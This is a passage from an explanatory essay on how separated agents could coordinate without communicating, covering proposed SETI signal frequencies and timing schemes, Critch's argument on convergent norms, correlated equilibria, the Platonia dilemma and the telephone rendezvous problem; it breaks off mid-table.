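Wright starts instead from a suggestion by the physicist Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed units of measurement that he thought would keep their meaning even for non-human cultures. They use only the speed of light c, the gravitational constant G and the reduced Planck constant ħ, which sets the scale of quantum effects. These combine to give a natural unit of time,

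t_P = √(ħG/c⁵),

or about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. A frequency based directly on it is useless for a beacon. Each photon would have so much energy that it would collide with the faint radiation filling space and turn into particles, so the signal would never arrive.

Wright therefore brings in another constant to lower the frequency. The fine-structure constant α, about 1/137, measures the strength of the electromagnetic force and has no units. Multiplying by α again and again gives a series of frequencies,

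ν_n = αⁿ / (2π t_P),

each 137 times lower than the one before. Wright calls the series a comb and each frequency a tooth. Tooth 13 is orange light with a wavelength of 610 nanometers, tooth 15 is a microwave frequency of 26.158 GHz, and tooth 16 is a radio frequency of 190.89 MHz.

Wright lists many points at which somebody else could reasonably have done this differently:

| Choice | Wright's main version | Alternatives |
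|---|---|---|
| Planck's constant | ħ, common among physicists | h, which is 2π times larger |
| Repeated multiplier | α | 1/e, about 0.37, or any other pure number |
| Unit of charge in α | The electron's | The smallest quark charge, a third as large, which makes α nine times smaller |
| Starting energy | The Planck energy | Half the energy in an electron's mass, since radio receivers work by moving electrons |
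| Powers of the multiplier | Whole numbers | Halves |
| Extra factors | None | 2, 3 or π |

The effect is large. The table below uses Wright's calculations for five versions of the comb and gives the teeth between 1 and 10 GHz, a range that many radio telescopes cover.

| Starting energy | Multiplier | Teeth between 1 and 10 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Planck energy, using ħ | α | None |
| Planck energy, using h throughout | α | 2.528 |
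| Planck energy, using ħ | 1/e | 1.070, 2.909, 7.908 |
| Planck energy, using h | 1/e | 2.683, 7.292 |
| Half the electron's mass energy | α | 1.278 |

The candidate frequencies are all different. If Alice and Bob agree on everything except whether to use Planck's constant (h) or the reduced Planck constant (ħ), Alice will listen at the wrong frequency.

They also need to agree on what counts as standing still, because motion shifts the frequency. Bob could correct his signal to the frame of the cosmic background radiation, the center of the galaxy, the average motion of nearby stars or the Sun. The Sun moves at about 370 km/s relative to the background radiation, so switching between those two frames can move the 26.158 GHz tooth by up to 32 MHz. Even if Alice picks the right frame, imperfect measurements leave her uncertain of the frequency by up to about 0.5 MHz.

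After publishing, Wright learned that Sivaram and others had used powers of α for the same purpose a year earlier. One of their frequencies is twice one of his, a mismatch that arose even though these researchers belong to one species and learned much the same physics.

Wright does not claim that his comb is better than earlier proposals, and he thinks there are probably many equally good frequencies that nobody has proposed yet. He suggests that a universal measure of mathematical simplicity might one day help rank them. But Alice and Bob would also have to agree on the measure.

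### The anti-solar point

A focal point can also be a place and a time. Once a year, an observer close to the plane of Earth's orbit would see Earth cross the face of the Sun. Seen from Earth, that observer lies directly opposite the Sun, at the anti-solar point. This point moves around the sky along the plane of Earth's orbit over the year, passing close to every star near that plane.

Astronomers on Earth have found many planets by watching stars dim as planets pass in front of them. The timing of the dimming shows how far a planet is from its star, and so whether it could have liquid water. If Bob's astronomers use the same method, they may have listed Earth as habitable, and Earth's passage across the Sun gives them a natural date for a signal. In *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026) take the middle of the passage as the moment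 to aim for.

By transmitting only while he sees Earth cross the Sun, Bob could send signals rarely and still have a good chance that Alice is listening. The crossing takes at most about 13 hours. If he put a whole year's energy into those hours, his signal would be about 670 times as strong as one he sent continuously. Alice would have only one point in the sky to watch at any moment.

Light's travel time makes this harder. If Bob is 100 light years away, he sees Earth's crossing 100 years late, and his signal takes another 100 years to arrive. For it to reach Earth during a later crossing, he has to correct for both delays, so he must know the distance to within about three light-hours, or roughly 4 parts in a million.

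Sheikh and colleagues think the transmitter should make this correction, since it probably has fewer targets than a listener would have to consider and is probably older and better equipped than we are. They also admit that, with better instruments, it might not need crossings to find planets. This is a serious problem for the scheme, because a transmitter that can do the calculation more easily may have less reason to consider the crossing important.

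*Exoplanets and SETI* (Wright, 2017) describes several other moments that astronomers have proposed, including alignments involving Jupiter, the times when two stars in a pair are closest together or farthest apart, and shared events such as supernovae. Alice could also watch Bob's planet as it crosses his star. His signal would then travel alongside the dimming that Alice sees, so neither would need to know the distance. But if Alice waits for Bob's planet to cross its star while Bob waits for Earth to cross the Sun, their timings may never match.

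### What the Allen Telescope Array has found

Until recently, radio astronomers had looked at the anti-solar point only by accident. They are now searching it deliberately with the Allen Telescope Array, a group of 42 dishes in northern California. In a pilot study over three nights in 2023, Sheikh and colleagues found no signal they could trace to that part of the sky.

*A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) reports on the main survey up to August 2026. In 126 observing sessions, the team made 10,511 usable five-minute observations, about 12% of the planned 87,660. The team searches from 2,356 to 3,700 MHz for practical reasons. Lower frequencies let the telescope cover more sky at once, but the lowest ones suffer badly from human interference. This range excludes the hydrogen line at 1,420 MHz, so the main survey would miss Bob if he used the anti-solar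 point to time his signal and transmitted at that frequency.

The team aims one beam at the anti-solar point and another slightly to the side. Interference from a satellite or a phone may show up in both beams, but a signal from a distant transmitter at the anti-solar point should be much stronger in the first. The signal's frequency should also drift, because the transmitter and Earth are moving relative to each other.

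Software found nearly 169 million narrow, drifting signals in the 84 sessions analyzed so far. Filtering left 11,212 plots for people to inspect, and the team has categorized 8,473 of them. These include 25 signals of interest, which are narrow, drift in frequency and are stronger in the beam aimed at the anti-solar point. The 25 signals come from 10 sky positions, with 14 from a single position in one session. The 14 are all within about 0.1 MHz of each other.

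None of the 25 is a detection, and Gerrard and Sheikh do not claim one. With so many signals to sort, some interference will probably get past the filters, and a single source could explain the group of 14. They have scheduled, or will schedule, new observations of all 10 positions. These may not settle the matter quickly, because if Bob transmits only during Earth's crossing, his next signal is a year away and silence before then would not be evidence against him.

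### Too many good ideas

If Alice picks a frequency to search and Bob picks one to transmit on, each at random from the same m equally good candidates, they match with probability 1/m. Each new proposal therefore lowers their chance of matching. With only the hydrogen line to choose from, they always match. If they also consider twice its frequency and π times its frequency, they match one time in three. Adding the seven comb frequencies between 1 and 10 GHz brings the list to ten and lowers the chance to one in ten.

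If Alice and Bob also have to pick the same one of five times and the same one of four frames, the options multiply to 200 combinations, and they match 0.5% of the time.

Extra candidates do little harm if one candidate remains the clear favorite. If Alice and Bob each independently choose the hydrogen line 90% of the time, they match at least 81% of the time, however long the list grows. But people who propose new candidates hope to draw others away from the favorite, and a proposal good enough to do so can make a match less likely.

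People usually reply that Alice and Bob can try several candidates at once. The table covers the case where all candidates are equally likely and each agent picks its own set at random.

| Candidates | Each tries one | Alice tries ten, Bob one | Each tries ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Trying several candidates works surprisingly well when both sides do it. If Alice and Bob each try ten out of 100, they have a better than even chance of trying at least one in common.

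Wright argues that adding his comb to the list can only help a search. That is true if Alice can add a frequency without giving up another, as she often can with a modern receiver. The anti-solar survey, for example, divides its range into about 700 million channels. That range happens to include three of the comb frequencies (2.528, 2.683 and 2.909 GHz) and twice the hydrogen line, so nobody had to choose between them.

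Searching everything still means missing weaker signals. With billions of channels, random noise will sometimes look like a signal, so astronomers have to ignore all but the strongest. Breakthrough Listen typically requires a signal to be 25 times the noise level. Wright estimates that a search limited to a few special frequencies could pick up signals several times weaker. Bob also loses range if he transmits on more frequencies. If he splits his power evenly between ten, a given receiver can detect each one only about a third as far away.

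Searching many places and times at once is harder than searching many frequencies. The anti-solar survey can record only two narrow beams at once, and no radio telescope watches the whole sky all the time. A focal point for where and when to look may therefore help Alice more now than one for frequency, though in 1959 a focal point for frequency would have helped her more.

Wright also proposes looking for combs with any starting point and any spacing. If Bob transmits at several frequencies, each lower than the last by the same factor, Alice could recognize the pattern without guessing his constants, as long as she guessed that he would send a comb.

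### Convergence on norms

Civilizations that cannot talk might also want to follow compatible rules of conduct. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that some moral questions have an answer that very different civilizations would converge on if they were trying to agree.

His main example is whether stealing is good or bad. By "stealing" he means, roughly, taking another agent's resources without permission and in a way that upsets its plans. By "bad" he means only that this counts against an action, other things being equal. He turns the question into a coordination game in which everyone in an enormous and varied population of civilizations has to answer "good" or "bad", and each wants to give the most common answer. All of this is common knowledge among the players.

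Critch thinks "bad" would win, for reasons that any of them could work out. A complex civilization needs its parts to have reliable access to resources, and it becomes less efficient if every part has to guard against every other. The same holds for groups within a civilization and for civilizations dealing with each other. It is much harder to describe a civilization that thrives because it approves of stealing. Anyone who notices this difference can expect others to notice it too, which is a further reason to choose "bad".

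He adds that a large population makes the answer easier to guess. Alice only has to give the most common answer, so it doesn't matter that a larger group is less likely to agree unanimously. If each member independently has a 60% chance of saying "bad", then "bad" wins a majority among 11 members 75% of the time and among 101 members 98% of the time. This helps Alice only if she already knows which way the population leans, so the conclusion depends mostly on the argument about resources.

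Critch does not claim that every civilization avoids stealing, or even disapproves of it. A civilization could know that "bad" is the expected answer and still steal. He also allows that a longer argument that only larger civilizations can follow might favor the other answer.

One critic objected that a civilization willing to rob outsiders would find the question badly put, because it would want to ask separately about stealing from its own members and stealing from others. It might expect the answer "bad" for the first and "good" for the second. Critch answered that groups themselves belong to something larger, which can suffer from theft between them just as a single group suffers from theft between its members. This seems persuasive for groups that deal with each other regularly but, as another reader pointed out, it is less clear why it should apply to civilizations that never meet.

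Alice also has to decide who belongs to the population. Critch suggests starting with any broad collection of minds, asking which collection each would think of, averaging the answers and repeating. A reader worried that this might end up favoring agents who give weight only to themselves, and neither proved what would happen.

A more basic objection is that other civilizations may never ask about stealing, because it might not come up as a moral issue for them. One example is a civilization of countless agents that all serve one central mind. The mind shuts agents down and reassigns their resources whenever that is efficient, much as a programmer might stop an AI coding agent that has gone wrong. The critic who gave this example suspected that Critch had picked the question because it matters so much to humans.

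Critch replied that he had started from mathematics. He was trying to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and saw that agents tend to last where others respect such boundaries. He only then looked for an English word for taking something across one. He also said his argument does not assume that real civilizations ask this question or try to agree on the answer. Those are conditions of the imagined game, and his claim concerns what real civilizations would say about that game. He added that working through the argument might lead some of them to start trying to agree.

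This answers the objection that Critch assumed too much, but it also limits what Alice can do with the result. The game gives every player the same question and the same two possible answers, so even random guessing would match half the time, but nobody gives Alice and Bob a question. Even if Critch is right about what Bob would say, Alice cannot rely on Bob to follow the rule unless he happens to think of the same question and wants to match her answer.

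## Using an astronomical event as a common clock

Alice and Bob can use an exploding star to coordinate even if neither ever hears from the other. Each sees the same explosion and can base a choice on it.

### Following a shared signal

A shared signal can help players who prefer different options, the case Schelling asked about. Suppose Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 2 if both use channel 1, Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 3 if both use channel 2, and neither gets anything if they use different channels. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each picks their preferred channel 60% of the time, so they match only 48% of the time and average 1.2 each.

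Now suppose both can see the same coin land, and each expects the other to use channel 1 on heads and channel 2 on tails. On heads, Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 2 if both follow the coin, and either would get nothing by switching channels alone. On tails the amounts are reversed. Neither can gain by ignoring the coin, so they always choose the same channel and average 2.5 each.

The economist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as the **correlated equilibrium**. It is a rule that gives each agent an action for every signal it might see, such that no agent gains by departing from the rule while the others follow it. The agents don't have to see exactly the same signal. If Bob misreads the coin one time in ten, he still expects 1.8 from following the rule on heads and only 0.3 from switching. The coin can help Alice and Bob because they have no plan and want different things, whereas shared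 random digits could not raise the average score of partners who had already agreed on their best plan.

Over long distances, the agents see the signal at different times. Suppose a controller on Earth and a crew on Mars choose their channel by whether the latest gamma-ray burst came from the northern or the southern sky. (A gamma-ray burst is a brief flash of high-energy radiation, usually from a distant galaxy.) When the planets are four light minutes apart, a burst arriving from Earth's side reaches Mars four minutes after it reaches Earth. If both choose during those four minutes, the controller uses the new burst and the crew uses the previous one.

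Earth and Mars can solve this because each knows where the other is and can calculate when the other will see the burst. Strangers lack this information and have never agreed on which event to use, or that north means channel 1. Astronomers have therefore looked for rules that strangers could each work out alone, and these mostly use an event to decide when to transmit and where to listen.

### The SETI ellipsoid

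The simplest rule is for Bob, the sender, to transmit in all directions as soon as he sees a conspicuous event. He then needs to power his beacon only occasionally, and Alice, the receiver, can calculate when to watch each star.

Let D be the distance from the event to Earth, d the distance from the event to Bob's star, and r the distance from his star to Earth. The event's light reaches Earth after a time D/c. It reaches Bob after d/c, and his signal needs another r/c to reach Alice. She therefore receives his signal later than the event's light by

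delay = (d + r − D) / c.

If θ is the angle between the event and Bob's star in Alice's sky, the law of cosines gives d = √(D² + r² − 2Dr cos θ).

The usual example is SN 1987A, a supernova about 168,000 light years away in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighboring galaxy. Its light reached Earth in 1987. Suppose Bob's star is 100 light years from Earth and 45 degrees from the supernova in our sky. His star is about 71 light years closer to the explosion than we are, so he saw it in 1916. The signal he sent then took 100 years to reach us and arrived in 2016, about 29 years after the supernova's own light.

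For an event this far away, the delay is very nearly r(1 − cos θ)/c. Stars at the same distance can therefore have very different dates:

| Angle between supernova and star | Supernova visible from the star | Signal reaches Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1887 | 1987 |
| 45° | 1916 | 2016 |
| 90° | 1987 | 2087 |
| 180° | 2087 | 2187 |

On any given date, d + r is the same for every star whose signal is due. In three dimensions, points whose distances from two fixed points add up to a constant form an ellipsoid, so these stars all lie on an ellipsoid with Earth and the supernova as its foci. Astronomers call it the SETI ellipsoid. It grows over time, and each star's signal is due when the surface reaches that star.

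Davenport, Cabrales and colleagues (2022), in *Searching the SETI Ellipsoid with Gaia*, used distances from the European satellite Gaia to apply this to 331,000 stars within 326 light years. In mid-2022, 134 of them were within a tenth of a light year of the SN 1987A ellipsoid. About 8% were already inside it, so Alice had missed any signals from those stars. Another 42% could not yet have seen the supernova. On average, about 734 of the stars cross the surface each year.

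An error in the distance to Bob's star matters much more than an error in the distance to SN 1987A. If Alice's distance to a star at 45 degrees is off by one light year, her date is off by three and a half months. The distance to the supernova is uncertain by about 3,900 light years, but for the star in the example this changes the date by only about three hours, because the error affects D and d almost equally.

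### Searches with Gaia and TESS

Davenport and colleagues found 5,658 stars that had crossed the ellipsoid since Gaia began observing in 2014. None matched any of the 19,355 alerts that Gaia scientists had published about objects changing in brightness. This rules out only dramatic or long-lasting changes, such as a star brightening like a nova, because the alerts do not cover every change that Gaia recorded.

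TESS, a NASA satellite that looks for planets, can detect much shorter signals. It measures some stars every two minutes and watches parts of the sky almost continuously for a year. In *Searching the SN 1987A SETI Ellipsoid with TESS*, Cabrales, Davenport and colleagues (2024) began with 14,614 stars that had nearly a full year of data. They found 32 that crossed the ellipsoid during that time, with crossing dates uncertain by less than half a year. One of these stars flared at about the right time, but it flares often, and the others did nothing unusual. They expect that a deliberate signal would have to change a star's measured brightness by at least 2–10% to stand out, so a fainter beacon could have gone unnoticed.

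Another search for changes in starlight used four supernovae, including the one that Chinese astronomers recorded in 1054. In *Signal Synchronization Strategies and Time Domain SETI with Gaia DR3*, Nilipour, Davenport and colleagues (2023) selected 868 variable stars, 465 of them with the ellipsoid and the rest with a scheme described below. They could analyze 779 of these, comparing each star's light before and after its date. They found no significant change in the stars that regularly eclipse each other. For the others, Gaia had taken too few measurements to separate a possible signal from noise.

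Nilipour and colleagues conclude that at most 0.47% of such stars host a civilization signaling this way, assuming a 50% chance of detecting each one. They call this a 95% limit, but the standard calculation with those assumptions gives about 0.77%.

Even that figure is probably too strict, because they set aside the errors in the distances to the supernovae. These errors hardly matter for SN 1987A, but they do matter for the other three supernovae, which were inside our galaxy. For example, the signal from a star about 900 light years away, at right angles to the supernova of 1054, was due in about 2016. The distance error that Nilipour and colleagues list for this supernova makes that date uncertain by nearly four years either way, while the Gaia data cover only three years.

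Larger surveys may not make the ellipsoid much more useful. The new Rubin Observatory in Chile sends alerts when objects change, but according to *Technosignature Searches with Real-time Alert Brokers* (2025), the ellipsoid is unlikely to be the most productive way to search those alerts for signs of technology.

### Concurrent signaling

The ellipsoid is useful only for stars whose distances Alice knows very accurately. About 0.5% of the variable stars in Gaia's catalog have distance errors below one light year, and all of those are within 2,000 light years. In 2019 the astrophysicist Naoki Seto proposed concurrent signaling, a scheme in which the distance to the transmitter does not matter.

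Seto (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing Technosignature Search Toward the Galactic Center*, explains it with an imaginary pulse of light. In the version that works with past events, the steps are:

1. Draw a straight line through space that ends at Earth, and find P, the point on it closest to the event.
2. Imagine a pulse that travels along the line towards Earth and passes P just as the event's light gets there.
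3. Every civilization between P and Earth transmits towards Earth at the moment the pulse would pass it.

All these signals travel alongside the pulse, so they arrive together. If one transmitter is 100 light years away and another is 1,000 light years behind it, Alice receives both by looking in one direction on one date. She only needs to know that they are closer than P. A civilization beyond P would have to transmit before it had seen the event.

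The timing follows from a right-angled triangle. If the event is at distance D and the line makes an angle θ with it in Alice's sky, P is D sin θ from the event and D cos θ from Earth. The pulse therefore arrives later than the event's own light by

delay = (D/c)(sin θ + cos θ − 1).

Every direction at the same angle from the event has the same delay, so on a given date Alice should search a ring of sky centered on the event. There are usually two rings, because two different angles give the same delay. The supernova of 1054 was about 6,300 light years away, and its light arrived about 972 years ago. By the formula, today's rings are 9.7 and 80.3 degrees from the supernova. Alice can search to a depth of about 6,200 light years along the first ring and about 1,060 along the second.

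The scheme is also easier for Bob, because at any moment he has to transmit only towards a ring of sky, rather than in every direction at once as the ellipsoid rule requires.

A civilization at P would transmit on seeing the event, as it would under the ellipsoid rule, while the others would wait for the imaginary pulse. In Seto's original version, the pulse passes P at the moment of the event, which removes sin θ from the formula and makes the delay zero or negative. Everyone then has to predict the event before seeing it. A neutron star merger could work, since gravitational waves might reveal its date in advance, but astronomers know of no suitable pair in our galaxy.

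Distance errors still matter, but now the relevant distance is the one to the event. Seto cites an error of about 20% for the supernova of 1054, so the inner ring could be anywhere from about 8 to 12.5 degrees from it on the sky. For a more precise clock, he turned to S2, a bright star that orbits the black hole at the Galactic Center every 16 years. Astronomers know the distance to the Center to within about 0.5%. But many stars orbit there, and Seto admits that it is not obvious which one to use. He chose S2 partly because it had received so much attention from human astronomers, which is a poor guide to what Bob would choose.

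### The Galactic Center and the brightest burst

In *Hybrid Strategy for Coordinated Interstellar Signaling*, Seto (2025) uses the Galactic Center as the reference location and a burst in a distant galaxy to set the time. The Galactic Center is easy for anyone in the galaxy to identify, and its distance is well measured.

By the time light from such a burst crosses our galaxy, its wavefront is almost flat. The scheme uses the position of this wavefront at the moment it reaches the Galactic Center. Let r be the distance from the Sun to the Center and θ the angle between the Center and the burst in Alice's sky. Measured towards the burst, the wavefront is then a distance h = r cos θ from the Sun. A line to Earth at an angle β from the burst crosses the wavefront h/cos β away, and an imaginary pulse sets off towards us from there. The burst's own light has only h left to travel, so the pulse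 arrives later by

delay = (h/c)(1/cos β − 1).

This gives a single ring around the burst. The ring starts as a point and grows. As before, every civilization between the wavefront and Earth transmits as the pulse passes it, so their distances cancel out of the calculation. The distance to the burst also cancels out if the burst is beyond our local group of galaxies.

Seto favors GRB 221009A, a burst that reached Earth on October 9, 2022, and that astronomers nicknamed the "brightest of all time". It delivered roughly 40 times as much energy per square centimeter as the next brightest on his list, and astronomers expect a burst this bright only about once in 10,000 years. It also appeared 4.3 degrees from the plane of the Milky Way, where stars are most crowded. Of the seven bright bursts he compares, only this one met both of his conditions on position. He estimates that a burst this bright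 and well placed might occur once in 100,000 years.

For this burst h is about 16,200 light years. Four years on, in October 2026, the ring is about 1.3 degrees from the burst, and the 0.5% error in the distance to the Galactic Center makes its position uncertain by only about 11 arcseconds. (The full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds across.)

Seto says the scheme can reduce the area of sky to search by a factor of at least 200, the inverse of 0.5%. This factor compares the ring with the whole disc of sky inside it. If we allow for an error of 0.5% in either direction, the ring is twice as wide and the factor is 100. Compared with the entire sky, the area is smaller by a factor of several hundred thousand. All these figures assume that Bob uses the same rule and the same burst. If he doesn't, Alice has no particular reason to look for him in the ring.

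### A first search of the ring

TESS observed the area around GRB 221009A for 53 days in the summer of 2024. In *A TESS Test of the Hybrid Ring Strategy for Technosignature Searches*, Seto (2026) used these existing data for the first search based on the scheme. The part of the ring that passed through the area in that time contained 1,035 stars, and 58 remained after Seto removed those with poor data or bright neighbors. Each star had its own predicted date, uncertain by 3.4 days either way, and Seto looked for a brightening that lasted a single 200-second exposure.

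Two stars brightened sharply on about the right dates, but Seto concludes that the instrument was responsible. In the first case, two nearby stars brightened in the same exposure. Real signals from stars at such different distances from the burst should have arrived about 20 days apart, so the coincidence is strong evidence against a real signal. The second case is less clear, because no star within 300 arcseconds brightened at the same time. Seto notes that the second star was near the edge of the detector and that, about two days earlier, it had shared a series of spikes with a star 771 arcseconds away.

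The search could detect only powerful transmitters. A civilization at a typical star in the sample, sending visible light through a 30-meter mirror for the full 200 seconds, would have needed about 53 gigawatts, roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. A 20-second flash would have needed ten times as much power. For the most favorable star, the figure was about 1 gigawatt. Seto did not correct for dust between the stars, which would raise all these figures.

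### Two bursts and no distances

In June 2026, Seto's *A Dual-Burst Geometrical Prescription for Concurrent Signaling* replaced the Galactic Center with a second burst, so the scheme no longer depends on any distance. The flat wavefronts of two distant bursts meet at particular points and times within our galaxy. Imaginary pulses start from these meetings, and Alice can work out the ring of directions from where and when she saw the two bursts.

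If the bursts are a small angle α apart in the sky, let u be the time since the second burst divided by the time between the two. The ring then has a radius of

α √(u(1 + u)),

and its center is uα from the second burst, on the side away from the first.

GRB 081102A and GRB 230409B, one of the pairs in Seto's list, were 1.01 degrees apart in the sky and occurred 14.4 years apart. In October 2026, three and a half years after the second burst, u is about 0.24. The ring then has a radius of about 0.56 degrees, and its position is uncertain by only about 1.5 arcseconds.

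This precision makes the choice of events harder. A catalog of N bursts contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 bursts give 4,950 pairs and 1,000 give nearly half a million. To narrow the choice, Seto suggests requiring GRB 221009A to be one of the two, which still leaves 99 possible partners in a catalog of 100 bursts.

### Agreeing on the event and the rule

The choice is already difficult with single events. Davenport and colleagues also drew ellipsoids for 278 novae, which are smaller stellar explosions. At the time, 36,135 of their 331,000 stars, about one in nine, were on or near at least one of these ellipsoids. If any nova could serve as the clock, the method would hardly narrow the search. They conclude that novae are probably too numerous to help choose which stars to monitor.

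GRB 221009A is a better candidate for a common clock than a nova because it was so far away that it looks about equally bright from everywhere in our galaxy. A nova or supernova inside the galaxy looks brighter to observers closer to it. But astronomers on Earth have recorded gamma-ray bursts only since the late 1960s. If Bob's civilization has kept records for 100,000 years, it has probably seen about ten bursts as bright as this one. Davenport and colleagues accept that we cannot know what would seem conspicuous to a civilization with a much longer history of observation.

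Alice and Bob can pick the same burst but follow different timing rules. Suppose Bob's star is 1,000 light years away and 1.27 degrees from GRB 221009A. If he transmitted on seeing the burst, as the ellipsoid rule requires, his signal would have reached Earth in January 2023. Under the hybrid scheme, it would arrive in October 2026. If Alice uses the wrong rule, she will look almost four years too early or too late, even with perfect measurements.

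Bob may also delay transmitting. Nilipour and colleagues suggest that he might wait until a supernova has faded so that he can send a copy of its rise and fall in brightness. Cabrales and colleagues recommend watching for an extra month or two, but admit that any choice is somewhat arbitrary.

So far there is no evidence that anyone uses any of these schemes. The failed searches are evidence only against civilizations that chose the event, rule and kind of signal that astronomers looked for.

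Continuing to look takes little effort because Gaia and TESS had already collected the data for other purposes. By the break-even rule, even a tiny chance of success could justify that effort. Bob's transmitter may need tens of gigawatts, so transmitting is much harder to justify at the same odds. If every civilization reasons this way, they will all listen without transmitting.

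## Dividing roles without agreeing who does what

Transmitting and listening are complementary roles, so if every civilization listens and none transmits, they have all made the same choice when different choices would have served them better. Agents who think alike find it harder to divide roles than to make matching choices.

If Alice and Bob start from the same information and reason in exactly the same way, they will pick the same channel in the matching game, even if their reasoning is poor. In the roles game, they are certain to fail, because any argument that leads Alice to transmit will lead Bob to transmit too. Thinking harder doesn't help Alice, since Bob will think harder in the same way.

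In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) tells a story in which you and your friend Jane have almost identical tastes in music. Two concerts fall on the same evening. You can't bear to miss concert A, and you would love a report on concert B from Jane because she shares your taste. But she will insist on going to concert A for the same reasons as you. If her taste were different enough for her to prefer B, you would have less reason to trust her report.

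Two people whose phone call drops face a similar problem. If both redial, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, neither phone rings. A convention of the kind Lewis described, such as having the original caller redial, can settle this, but only because both people know who made the call.

### Choosing roles at random

If nothing tells Alice and Bob apart, they have to use a symmetric strategy, and it has to be random. Suppose each transmits with probability p and otherwise listens. They succeed if exactly one of them transmits, which happens with probability

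2p(1 − p).

Suppose Alice and Bob each transmit with probability p and otherwise listen, and they succeed if exactly one of them transmits. Their chance of success is highest at p = 1/2, where they succeed half the time. At p = 0.1 they succeed only 18% of the time, because usually both listen. If Bob tosses a fair coin, Alice has a 50% chance of success whatever she does, and the same holds for Bob if Alice tosses one, so neither can improve the odds by changing strategy alone.

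If two agents choose their roles by flipping coins, the flips have to be independent. Two copies of a program that use the same random-number generator with the same starting value will get the same result and choose the same role. Exact duplicates would need a source of randomness that differs between them, such as electrical noise.

If Alice and Bob can keep trying and can tell when they have succeeded, they need two attempts on average, and they fail ten times in a row less than 0.1% of the time. Once they succeed, they can keep the same roles. But if they are spacelike separated and the task allows only one attempt, they cannot do better than a 50% chance of success.

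### One volunteer among twenty

Hofstadter extends the problem to a larger group in a puzzle he calls the Platonia dilemma. A trillionaire writes to twenty people who cannot identify or contact each other. Each may send a telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one person does, that person wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody wins anything.

If all twenty reason their way to the same definite choice, either twenty telegrams arrive or none do. So each should send one with some probability p. With N people, the chance that exactly one sends is

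N p (1 − p)^(N − 1).

The slope of this expression has the same sign as 1 − Np, so the expression rises until p = 1/N and then falls. For twenty people, the best common probability is 1/20, and the chance of success is (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%.

| Chance that each person sends | Nobody sends | Exactly one sends | Two or more send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| 1/20 | 36% | 38% | 26% |
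| 1/10 | 12% | 27% | 61% |
| 1/2 | almost never | 0.002% | almost always |

A coin toss is the best method for two people but almost never works for twenty. With the right p, the chance of success falls only to 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows.

To choose p, the participants need to know how many of them there are. If each assumes there are twenty and uses 1/20, they succeed 27% of the time when there are really forty and 20% of the time when there are really five. Civilizations that wanted exactly one of them to act would have to guess how many of them there are, and their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

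People often object that someone whose die comes up "don't send" has nothing to lose by sending anyway. Hofstadter answers that a person who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to follow the die. For those who doubt their willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and immediately sends the telegram or cancels it for good.

The button would work for anyone who pressed it, but it doesn't give a person who wants the billion a reason to press it. If the other nineteen obey their dice, someone who sends regardless wins 38% of the time, compared with about 1.9% for someone who obeys. (Whether she should expect the others to cheat if she does is a question about treating choices as evidence.)

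People are tempted to override their dice because only one person gets the prize. Suppose instead that all twenty care only that exactly one telegram arrives. If nineteen of them each send with probability 1/20, the chance of success is 38% whether or not the last person sends, so she has no reason to override her die. Distant partners with a shared goal don't face this temptation either.

### The telephone problem

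Agents who can make many attempts need a plan for the whole series. In 1976 the mathematician Steve Alpern posed what researchers now call the telephone problem. *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2026) describes it as innocent-looking. Two rooms each contain n telephones, and each telephone is wired to one in the other room. In each round, a player in each room picks up one telephone and says hello. The players want to reach each other as soon as possible.

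The telephones all look alike, and the players have no common way to number them, so they cannot use a focal point. Two radios searching for a shared frequency can face the same problem. Researchers usually talk about locations where players meet, rather than telephones.

Suppose first that the players already have different roles. One picks up the same telephone every round, while the other tries all n in random order. The right telephone is equally likely to come up in any round from 1 to n, so the players need (n + 1)/2 rounds on average, or 5.5 with ten telephones.

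Dani, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Codes, Lower Bounds, and Phase Transitions in the Symmetric Rendezvous Problem*, give a short proof that no plan has a lower average:

1. The players know nothing about the wiring, so whatever they do, they pick up a connected pair with probability 1/n in any given round.
2. The chance that they have connected at least once in t rounds is therefore at most t/n, and the chance that they are still searching is at least 1 − t/n.
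3. The average number of rounds is the sum, over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the chance that they are still searching after t rounds. Adding up 1 − t/n from t = 0 to t = n gives (n + 1)/2.

This plan is called "wait for mommy", because parents often tell children to stay where they are if they get lost. It fails if both players stay put. If both pick a telephone at random every round, they will eventually connect, but this takes n rounds on average, nearly twice as long as the plan does when it works.

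### The Anderson–Weber strategy

In 1990 Anderson and Weber proposed that indistinguishable players should choose their roles at random and keep them for blocks of n − 1 steps, where n is the number of locations. Each player treats the first location visited as home. At the start of each block, each player independently chooses either to stay home for the whole block, with probability θ, or to tour the other n − 1 locations in random order. If they haven't met by the end of the block, they choose again.

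*On the effect of symmetry requirement for rendezvous on the complete graph* (Bonamy, Pilipczuk and Sereni, 2020) describes this as randomly casting each player as the baby or the mommy. When the players get different roles, they are certain to meet within the block.

Papers give different figures for the same strategy because they count steps differently. Some assume that the players start at different locations, while others let them start anywhere, so that they meet immediately with probability 1/n. To convert the first kind of average to the second, we multiply by (n − 1)/n and then add 1 if the initial choice counts as step 1. The table shows this conversion for the Anderson–Weber strategy with the best value of θ.

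| Counting convention | Used by | One waits, one searches | Anderson–Weber, 3 locations | Anderson–Weber, 4 locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting locations, first move is step 1 | Weber | n/2 | 2.5 | 3.425 |
| Random start, first choice is step 1 | Dani and colleagues, Bonamy and colleagues | (n + 1)/2 | 2.667 | 3.568 |
| Random start, first choice is time 0 | Cembrano and colleagues | (n − 1)/2 | 1.667 | 2.568 |

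For three locations the calculation is short. The best plan is to stay with probability 1/3 and tour with probability 2/3, in blocks of two steps. With different starting locations, each block goes as follows:

| What the players do | Probability | Chance of meeting in the block |
|---|---|---|
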